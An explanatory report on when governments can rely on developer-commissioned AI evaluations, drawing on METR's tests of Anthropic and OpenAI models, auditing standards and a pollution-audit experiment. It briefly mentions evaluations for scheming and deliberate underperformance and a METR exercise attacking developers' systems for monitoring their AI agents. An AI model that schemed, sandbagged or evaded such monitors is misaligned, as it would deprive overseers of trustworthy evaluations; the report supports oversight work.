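# Government reliance on third-party AI evaluations commissioned by developers

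## What are developer-commissioned evaluations, and who carries them out?

A developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI. It usually publishes a system card with each new model, describing the model's capabilities and risks and the tests behind those judgements. The developer does much of the testing itself. It also contracts outside organisations to test the model, or gives them access to do so, and reports their findings in the card. Such an assessment is a commissioned evaluation, whether or not the developer pays for it, and the outside organisation is the evaluator. Governments also have their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European AI Office. These government evaluators read the same system cards and have to decide how far to rely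 on another body's work, that is, how far to use it as evidence for their own conclusions instead of doing all of that work themselves.

### An example from September 2026

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) addresses whether the model can speed up AI research. Anthropic writes that the model remains far from substituting for the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", but does not state in that sentence who did the testing, for how long or on what terms.

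*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR (2026) published its summary of the evaluation, along with the terms, on its own website under a "note on independence". Anthropic did not pay METR. METR had 10 business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model, and used five tasks to test the model's capabilities. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the text that went into the system card.

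Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*, a Spanish-language news report, summarizes METR's main conclusions. METR found that Claude Opus 5.5 made moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, with no sudden jump. On long tasks, METR saw weaknesses that a human specialist would probably have avoided. It thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development (AI R&D).

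A reader who looks can find out that Anthropic paid METR no fee, that the access lasted about two weeks and that Anthropic influenced the wording, but can't tell from the final text alone how the draft read before Anthropic saw it. What METR tested also differs from what Anthropic used the test to support. METR asked whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating research at Anthropic, and said it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's determination was about a specific threshold, a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's findings can be consistent with that determination without METR having checked it, and a government evaluator who took "consistent with" to mean "confirmed by" would be crediting METR with a verification it had expressly disclaimed.

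The terms can change from one job to the next, even for the same evaluator. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published. Publication control is any power a developer has to approve, edit, redact, delay or prevent the release of an evaluator's findings, and required approval is a strong form of it. OpenAI did give METR fairly generous access, supplying the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before it answers) and updated answers to a risk questionnaire.

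An evaluator's independence is its freedom from ties that could sway it. Payment, access and control over wording all affect independence, as do employment and other business with the developer. Objectivity, by contrast, means judging the evidence without bias. Independence protects objectivity but does not guarantee it, and an evaluator with ties to the developer may still judge fairly.

### First, second and third parties

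Developers and evaluators mostly call this work "third-party" assessment. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, defines the term more narrowly. Under its definitions, an assessment is first-party if the developer's own staff carry it out, second-party if the developer hires a contractor to do it, and third-party only if it is done by outsiders who are not under contract to the developer.

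By that standard, a good deal of "third-party" evaluation is second-party. The contract excerpts that OpenAI appended to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show this fairly clearly. The post refers to independent third-party assessors, but in the contracts the assessor is a "Supplier" that performs "Services for OpenAI". Its results count as OpenAI's confidential information, and it needs OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. The assessor is therefore a contractor and OpenAI its client, which the term "third-party" obscures. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, as direct payment, free model use or both, though some decline it, and no payment depends on the result. None of this makes the work bad, and whether payment changes findings is a separate, empirical question.

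Unpaid work is harder to classify. METR took no fee for testing Claude Opus 5.5, so "contractor" fits poorly, yet it worked under an agreement with Anthropic and used access that Anthropic granted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, labeling 12 of them "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three are clear cases of third-party work in the strict sense. They concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers are Chinese companies that let anyone download the models.

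Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without the developer's cooperation, and METR occasionally does. Before release, only the developer can provide access, so an evaluation early enough to affect a release decision normally depends on an agreement with the developer. Only a legal right of access could change that. "Commissioned evaluation" is the more useful term here because it covers both paid contracts and unpaid access and leaves open how independent the evaluator is.

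Developers report government tests in the same documents as commissioned ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 lists UK AISI's testing of the model's cyber safeguards next to external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes results from UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practice attacks, alongside Anthropic's own. Readers have to distinguish the government tests from commissioned work, since "external" can refer to either a public body or a supplier in the same document.

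### What evaluators do

OpenAI sorts its outside work into independent evaluation, methodology review and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and makes its own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous work, offensive hacking, planning for biology laboratories and scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend). The tests included METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human, and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. OpenAI gave the evaluators early versions of the model. Those who tested hacking and biology received it both with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its chain of thought, which may show signs of deliberate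 underperformance that are not visible in the answers alone.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outside evaluators review its methods and results. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it further trained copies of the model for harmful uses, to estimate how dangerous a malicious person could make it in biology or hacking. Because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure for such an experiment, OpenAI shared its methods and results with evaluators over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, and recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had not adopted the others. METR published its own summary of the review in October 2025.

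Probing by subject experts is looser. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to work through biological scenarios of their own, using a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. The specialists scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used these scores in its assessment, but the panel issued no verdict of its own, so this work is closer to expert advice than to an outside evaluation.

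The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, groups evaluations by purpose instead. Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. An evaluator may rerun the tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or trace the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. Robustness means testing the same safety claim with different methods, or attacking the safeguards to see whether they hold. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

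What a government can conclude from an assessment depends heavily on which of these types it was. Suppose a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous capability. An evaluator who reruns the tests may find a scoring error, or find that slightly rewording the questions changes the result. Someone who reviews only the design will miss both because they don't run the tests, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. The Forum also notes that reviewers of the overall argument work from documents, which describe how a safeguard should operate, not necessarily how it does. Supplementation, by the Forum's account, is less about evaluating safety claims than about building a specialised test or adding staff in a busy period, so a government that treated it as a second opinion would still be relying on the developer's judgement.

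METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that a commissioned review can criticise the developer's conclusions. Anthropic publishes these reports to argue that the risks from its models are acceptable. In its February report, it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed that section with the help of non-public material and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was milder about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much deeper access for this review but could not share most of the basis for its judgement,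 because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator given access by a developer may still publish conclusions the developer doesn't welcome. However, this evaluator was unpaid and had a public profile, and a paid one with weaker publication rights might not have done the same.

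Some evaluators test the company's defences instead of the model. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control.

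### Who the evaluators are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws on outside verification. The Frontier Model Forum also says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments.

METR says that it depends on donations, that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies do give it free use of their models. UK AISI is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help on loss-of-control risks. A government evaluator that relies on METR may therefore be relying on an organisation it helps to fund, which is a different kind of tie from METR's tie to the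 developer.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is one of the more commercial evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is working with Faculty on model evaluations and adversarial testing. NPR reports that Accenture also has another business relationship with Anthropic, promoting companies' use of Anthropic's AI tools. Under the plan, Accenture staff would be embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

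The table covers evaluators that developers or the press have recently named. "Not checked" does not imply that the organisation conceals the answer.

| Evaluator | Legal form | What it tests | Stated source of income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous capabilities, AI R&D, loss of control | Donations; small European AI Office contract; no money from AI companies, but free model use | METR |
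| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological capabilities | Not checked | NPR |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Loss of control | Not checked | NPR |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Not checked | Not checked | NPR |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | General model evaluations, adversarial testing, intended behaviour | Not checked | Reuters |
| Apollo Research | Not checked | Scheming | Not checked | OpenAI |
| Irregular | Not checked | Offensive hacking | Not checked | OpenAI |

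OpenAI says that some assessors turn down its money but does not say which, so the open entries remain unsettled. Evaluators have begun to close such gaps themselves. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about the terms of the work and conflicts of interest. According to SecureBio's answers, reported by NPR, OpenAI agreed to five business days of testing for its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, called transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now", but he also ranked evaluation results among the best evidence on the safety of the companies' models.

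### The 2023 pilots

Commissioned evaluations of this kind date back to early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team became a separate organisation later that year and took the name METR in December.

OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, and ARC could not fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on particular tasks to see what it could then do. OpenAI acknowledged both limits in the GPT-4 system card and wrote that a reliable judgement about the risky capabilities in question would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

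Even so, some people came to think of METR as an auditor. METR responded publicly that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that the exercises were informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and provided no meaningful oversight. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would inform release decisions, and it had lacked the access needed to evaluate the models properly. It added that its chances of growing into a larger role would depend partly on whether governments required companies to give access, and on whether governments preferred to use outside evaluators or to conduct audits in-house.

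METR staff have since made a similar distinction. In reply to questions about a later METR report that OpenAI had reviewed before publication, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions had not affected its conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

The 2023 disclaimer no longer applies unchanged to everything METR does. By October 2026, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. Other evaluators work on terms closer to the old ones. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access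 tiers and needs approval to publish. Both kinds of work carry the same label, so a government has to ask about the terms each time.

### Why governments want this work

The public bodies that test AI models say they want outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". The Network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, and UK AISI says such guidance should make evaluations easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum says that, without technical standards, evaluators design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare.

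Time is the most obvious reason. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 60 days apart. If a proper evaluation takes four weeks, a single team working on one subject at a time could finish two between those releases, such as biology and hacking. It would have no time to evaluate AI R&D or scheming, or to test any other company's models. A public body with few staff can hardly do all of this work alone.

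Expertise is also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked for the UK government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the right skills will probably have had contact with the companies already. Governments recruit from the same small group, so hiring their own evaluators does not remove the problem of ties to developers.

Outside evaluations also let a government assign its own staff to tests that nobody else can do. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may lack the data or expertise for highly specialised or classified subjects. A government evaluator with security clearances could concentrate on those subjects and use commissioned findings for others. It could use the findings to help decide what to test next, as one piece of evidence among several, or in place of its own test. The last use requires far more confidence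 in the evaluator than the other two. The gpt-oss experiments needed infrastructure that few bodies outside the large AI companies possess. In such cases, a government may have no practical way to run the test itself, and its choice is then between a reviewed result from the developer and an unreviewed one.

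## What should a government evaluator check before relying on one?

Financial auditors deal with a similar problem. A company may hire a geologist to value a mine, or an actuary to estimate the future cost of a pension scheme, and use those figures in its accounts. The auditor lacks the specialist's expertise but has to decide how much of the work to accept.

The IAASB (2026), the board that writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), calls such a specialist a "management's expert", meaning a person or organisation with expertise outside accounting whose work the company uses to prepare its financial statements. The definition does not mention payment. METR took no fee for testing Claude Opus 5.5, but by analogy it was Anthropic's expert, because Anthropic used the findings in its system card.

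### Rules for the company's expert

ISA 500 is the standard on audit evidence. The UK version, issued by the audit regulator, the FRC, requires the auditor to evaluate an expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, and to understand the expert's work in as much depth as its importance to the audit warrants. The Australian standard-setter, the AUASB, also has the auditor record whether the work is appropriate evidence for the particular claim in the accounts.

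Competence is the expert's level of expertise, while capability is the expert's ability to use it in the circumstances of the job, such as the time and resources available.

Readers of an AI evaluation can easily overlook whether the evaluator was able to do the work well. For example, SecureBio had little time with Astra, which a reader who checked only its reputation in biosecurity would miss.

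The US rules on objectivity, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), are more specific. Under *AS 1105*, the auditor assesses whether the company can significantly affect the specialist's judgements or findings through employment, money, ownership, contractual rights or other business. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol would count as a means of influence even if no money changed hands. The PCAOB suggests reviewing the contract between the company and the specialist, and the specialist's answers to a questionnaire about its ties to the company. A government evaluator could ask for both documents.

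AS 1105 requires the auditor to test whether the data the company gave the specialist were accurate and complete, and to judge whether the specialist's assumptions and methods were reasonable. In an AI evaluation, the developer supplies the model, so a government evaluator should first establish which version the third party received and whether its safeguards were on. The auditor must also decide whether the findings support the company's specific claim. METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cannot confirm Anthropic's claim about its twofold threshold.

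Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to AI in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They argue that a finding should hold only for the version, uses and conditions the evaluator examined, and that a new version must be examined again. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, would make this rule easier to apply by asking evaluators to state why they developed a test, which risks it addresses and which contexts its results apply to.

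The label "external testing" in a system card should not by itself give an evaluation more credibility. Auditing has a similar rule. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023), an organisation acting as management's expert does not count as an external information source for the information it provides in that role.

AS 1105 also covers outside information that the company passes to the auditor in electronic form. The auditor must find out how the company received and handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or the controls that would prevent changes. A system card that summarises an evaluator's findings is similar. The obvious check is to compare the card with the evaluator's own report. For Claude Opus 5.5, a government would also need METR's draft from before Anthropic's review.

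How much checking is enough depends on the case. The PCAOB wants more persuasive evidence when the specialist's work matters more to the auditor's conclusion, the risk of error is higher, the company has more influence over the specialist, or the specialist is less skilled. According to CFO Dive, the PCAOB has said that an auditor need not repeat the specialist's work, but must evaluate whether it provides enough appropriate evidence for the conclusion.

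### The auditor's own expert and the company's internal auditors

An auditor can also bring in its own expert, under ISA 620. The auditor must evaluate the same three qualities and, if the expert is external, ask about interests and relationships that could threaten objectivity. The consequence of failing is different, though, because the current standard implies, but does not state, that an auditor may not use an expert who fails. Amendments from January 2026 make this ban explicit for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Under the amendments, the auditor must not use the expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or if no safeguard can reduce the threats to objectivity to an acceptable level.

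The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) gives consistency as a reason for the change, since an explicit rule leaves less room for exceptions and differing interpretations. Some commenters on the draft worried about places where experts are scarce, and wanted it made clear that safeguards can make an expert with ties acceptable. The board kept safeguards as an option for problems with an expert's objectivity, but not for problems with competence or capability. Experts in AI evaluation are also scarce, so a government that ruled out everyone with any tie to a developer might have nobody left to hire.

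The test is less absolute for a company's expert. AUASB's *Considerations in Determining the Information to Be Used as Audit Evidence* treats competence, capability and objectivity as factors that affect how persuasive the expert's work is as evidence. The difference seems sensible because an auditor's own expert in effect supplies part of the auditor's judgement, whereas the company's expert supplies evidence that the auditor can discount. A government evaluator could do the same, setting minimum conditions for the specialists it hires and weighting developer-commissioned evaluations according to the terms of the commission.

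A government without the expertise to judge a commissioned evaluation can hire someone who has it. In financial audits, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* allows for this: a specialist engaged by the auditor may evaluate the work of the company's specialist. The two should not be the same person. The IAASB warns that safeguards may be unable to fix the threat that arises when the auditor's proposed expert is already management's expert. Governments could easily face the same problem, because there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide. For example, the European AI Office already pays METR for technical help. If the Office asked METR to assess a system card that relied on METR's testing, METR would be reviewing its own work.

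A developer's in-house safety team is more like a company's internal auditors, whom ISA 610 covers. The external auditor may use their work only if they are competent, their position in the company supports their objectivity, and they follow a systematic and disciplined approach that includes quality control. Even then, the external auditor must repeat some of their work and do more of the audit work directly where it involves more judgement or greater risk. Many results in a system card come from in-house teams, and a government that adopted the same rule would rerun at least a few of the tests before accepting those results.

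A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence can withhold the clean opinion that the company needs. Unless the law gives a government evaluator some similar power, the developer can refuse its requests for the contract, the draft and the data.

### Degrees of reliance

A government evaluator can rely on a commissioned evaluation fully, partly or not at all. Full reliance means accepting the result without further testing. That may be reasonable when the result matters little to the government's decision, or when the commissioned evaluator was skilled and had enough time, and the developer had little control over the work.

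If the government has more doubt, it can review the evaluator's working papers. These would include the list of tasks, the prompts, the model's full responses, the scoring rules and any runs the evaluator discarded. The review can reveal that the evaluator reported only the reassuring tests or drew a conclusion the data do not support, but it will probably not reveal that the developer supplied a weaker version of the model than the one it released. The government also needs the unredacted papers. For example, a government with only the public version of METR's August review could not retrace METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions.

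Repeating a sample is a stronger check because the government produces some results itself. Under AS 1105, an auditor who picks out suspicious or important items cannot project the results onto everything else, so estimating the overall error rate requires a representative sample. If an evaluator had mis-scored 5% of a large set of responses, for example, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one error, and a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance. Neither sample would reveal a test that the evaluator ran but left out of the report.

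Repeating the whole evaluation gives the government the most direct evidence, but few governments can do it. It requires access to the same model, computing power, skilled staff and often the evaluator's private test questions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by the ten members of the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but the paper found no record of it running a model. An institute in that position could not realistically repeat a full evaluation. Repetition would also reproduce any flaw in the original test, so a government that doubts the method should design a different one.

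Finally, a government can use the report merely as a lead. If an evaluator mentions odd behaviour in one area, the government can test that area itself without giving the evaluator's conclusion any weight. This requires almost no trust and makes sense even when the evaluator is not very independent.

A government may be able to rely on some claims in a report more than others. Despite METR's limited time with Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's edits to the summary, a government could reasonably treat the report's finding of no sudden jump in capability as support for its own view. But the report gives at most a reason to investigate further whether Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold.

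### Criteria written for AI evaluations

Auditing standards do not specify what access to an AI model is sufficient or what an evaluator should publish about it. Three recent documents are more specific. AEF-1, which Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list of facts that every evaluation report should disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller audit of a developer and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

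| Document | Independence | Access | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Few conflicts of interest; evaluator controls scope, methods and presentation | Open-ended queries at minimum, ideally the model's internals; enough time and computing power | Transparent methods and results |
| Audit Cards | Disclosure of how the developer or others chose and paid the evaluator | Disclosure of model access, safeguards, time, computing power and funding | Reasons for choices, assumptions, limitations and any independent review |
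| AI Assurance Levels | Disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms, waiting periods between industry and audit jobs | Non-public information in proportion to the level, including training records and staff interviews | Standard report stating scope, level, reasoning and conclusions; full version for the board and sometimes regulators |

AEF-1 is the most practical of the three for a government that must decide quickly, because it concerns the conditions of a single evaluation. The Forum issued it on 4 December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, and the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research organisation RAND. Evaluators therefore wrote the standard for their own work, which helps explain its emphasis on time and access, both of which they have trouble getting.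 It also means a claim to follow AEF-1 needs checking like any other.

SecureBio has published a detailed account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model without safety training or filters, so that it can test what the model could do if someone got past them. It discloses whether it was paid and refuses payment that depends on results. Developers can identify confidential business information for removal but may not redact results to hide poor performance, and SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions private to check whether a model does better on questions that may have leaked.

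These are good rules, but a particular contract may not follow them. SecureBio needs approval to publish its review for Anthropic, even though it promises in its principles to control the analysis and write-up of its public reports. These are consistent if SecureBio doesn't count that review as one of its own public reports. A government evaluator would have to see the contract to know whether that is the case.

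Audit Cards calls for disclosure but sets no minimum standard, so a report could score well by disclosing that the developer paid the evaluator, chose the tests and allowed two days for testing. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, the item on how evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all developers' own papers, gave any information on integrity. Reports from METR and government institutes scored zero on it. The scores measure only disclosure, so they do not show that the work was biased. Practice has since improved in places. For example, METR's note on Claude Opus 5.5 covers payment, access and editing. Still, a government that wants this information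 from evaluators should probably publish it about its own tests too.

The AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an audit depends on the developer's word. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

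A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. If so, even the best commissioned evaluations at the time could not rule out that a developer had misled the evaluator. The embedded evaluators who began work at Anthropic later that year have access closer to what AAL-2 requires, but AAL-2 also calls for a company-wide assessment. The paper's many co-authors include staff from METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, so prospective auditors helped develop this framework too.

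Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to carry an expiry condition, so that it lapses when a key assumption no longer holds. A government that used an evaluation of Claude Opus 5 to judge Claude Opus 5.5 would need a reason to think the differences between the models did not matter.

### What a clean report is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the developer's influence can matter. Suppose a government thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An evaluator's test detects 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of safe ones. The evaluator issues a clean report.

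The weight of that report depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report if the model is dangerous divided by the probability of one if it is safe. Here it is 20% divided by 95%, or about 0.21. To update its view, the government uses this rule:

odds of danger after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If 10% of models are dangerous, then out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The test clears 20 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones, so 20 of the 875 clean reports, or about 2.3%, are about dangerous models. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.3%.

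Now suppose half of the adverse findings on dangerous models are softened into clean reports before publication. The test still detects 80 dangerous models, but 40 of them now receive clean reports. With the 20 that the test missed, 60 of the 915 clean reports are for dangerous models. The likelihood ratio rises to about 0.63, and a clean report lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 6.6%. Whether payment softens findings, and how often, is an empirical question. A developer that blocks adverse reports would similarly mislead a reader who took the absence of a report as reassurance.

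A better test would not solve this problem. If the test detected 99% of dangerous models, a clean report from an honest evaluation would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.1%. If half of the adverse findings were softened, a clean report would lower that chance only to about 5.6%, hardly better than with the weaker test. Once softening is common, a government gains more from securing the evaluator's freedom to publish than from improving the test.

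A government can also use this calculation to estimate how much softening it can tolerate. Suppose it would skip its own test if the chance of danger were below 5%. With the original test, a clean report meets that threshold only if fewer than about 31% of the adverse findings on dangerous models are softened. Nobody is likely to know the true rate, but a government that thinks it could plausibly be higher has reason to review the working papers or repeat a sample.

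Adverse reports are different. The table includes false alarms, meaning adverse findings on models that are in fact safe.

| Adverse findings softened | Chance of danger after a clean report | Chance of danger after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 64% |
| Half of those on dangerous models, no false alarms | 6.6% | 47% |
| Half of all adverse findings | 6.4% | 64% |
| Half of those on dangerous models, 80% of false alarms | 6.3% | 82% |

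If the evaluator softens true findings and false alarms at the same rate, adverse reports become rarer, but each one is still equally strong evidence of a problem. A bias towards clean reports cannot explain why an adverse one appeared. If the evaluator is easier to talk out of false alarms, because the evidence for them is weaker, the remaining adverse reports are stronger evidence than those of an unbiased evaluator.

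The 47% case is the exception. It could arise if a developer contested the most serious findings hardest, because they would do it the most damage, and let minor false alarms stand. Even then, an adverse report would raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to 47%, which is ample reason for a government to run its own test.

This reasoning applies only to bias in the developer's favour. If an evaluator stood to gain funding or reputation from alarming results, a government would need to give more weight to its clean reports and less to its adverse ones. An evaluator can also be wrong without being biased. When METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report, a government could set aside the worry that METR was too kind to Anthropic, but it would still have to consider whether METR was right.

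## Does payment by the developer change what evaluators report?

Evidence from other fields suggests that payment by the developer can change what evaluators report. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once the plants they inspected no longer chose and paid them. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so a government has to judge how far such results apply to AI evaluation.

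### How payment can affect a report

A developer that pays for an evaluation usually chooses the evaluator too, and can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that evaluators who need steady demand from AI companies have a reason to produce favourable assessments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an evaluator about to publish an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

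Apollo Research and OpenAI both rule out payment that depends on the result. A developer could still reward an evaluator for a favorable report by giving it the next contract.

An evaluator has more to lose if it also has other business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Suppose a consultancy earned $200,000 from evaluating a developer's models and $5 million from advising the developer. A harsh evaluation could lose it the advisory income, which is 25 times the evaluation fee, and a government that asked only about the fee would not learn of that risk.

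Reports can also become more favourable even if no evaluator softens its findings. Suppose two honest evaluators disagree about how much help a model must give a novice before it counts as dangerous. If the developer keeps hiring the one with the higher threshold, it will get more clean reports. Investigating that evaluator's honesty would not reveal the effect of the developer's choice. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and who pays.

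Evaluators who favour a client may not know they are doing it. Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that unconscious bias distorts financial audits more than deliberate corruption does. Auditors make many ambiguous judgements, and people tend to resolve ambiguity in favour of those they work for. Each small concession also makes the next one easier to justify.

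AI evaluation is often ambiguous in this way. If a model fails a task because a software tool crashed, the evaluator can defensibly count the failure, repeat the run or drop the task. An evaluator who chose whichever option suited the client in a hundred such cases could make the model look noticeably weaker and still sincerely believe the result.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this idea in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010) by having participants play auditors for either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. Participants' valuations favoured their own client, even in private estimates for which the researchers rewarded accuracy. If they had only been trying to please the client, the reward would have removed the bias, so they probably believed their own valuations. However, they were playing a role in a short exercise. Professional evaluators' training and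 reputations might reduce the bias, though perhaps not after years with one client.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the bias is deliberate or unconscious. The threat of punishment may deter an evaluator who knows that a finding is too lenient, but it has much less effect on one who thinks the finding is right. For unconscious bias, a government would do better to change who selects and pays the evaluator, or to have the evaluator set the rules for ambiguous cases before seeing any results.

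### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

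Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, of which they put 233 in the treatment group and left 240 under the usual system. For the treatment group they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover real measurements.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
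- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported about 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, but the true share was about 59% according to the back-checks. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

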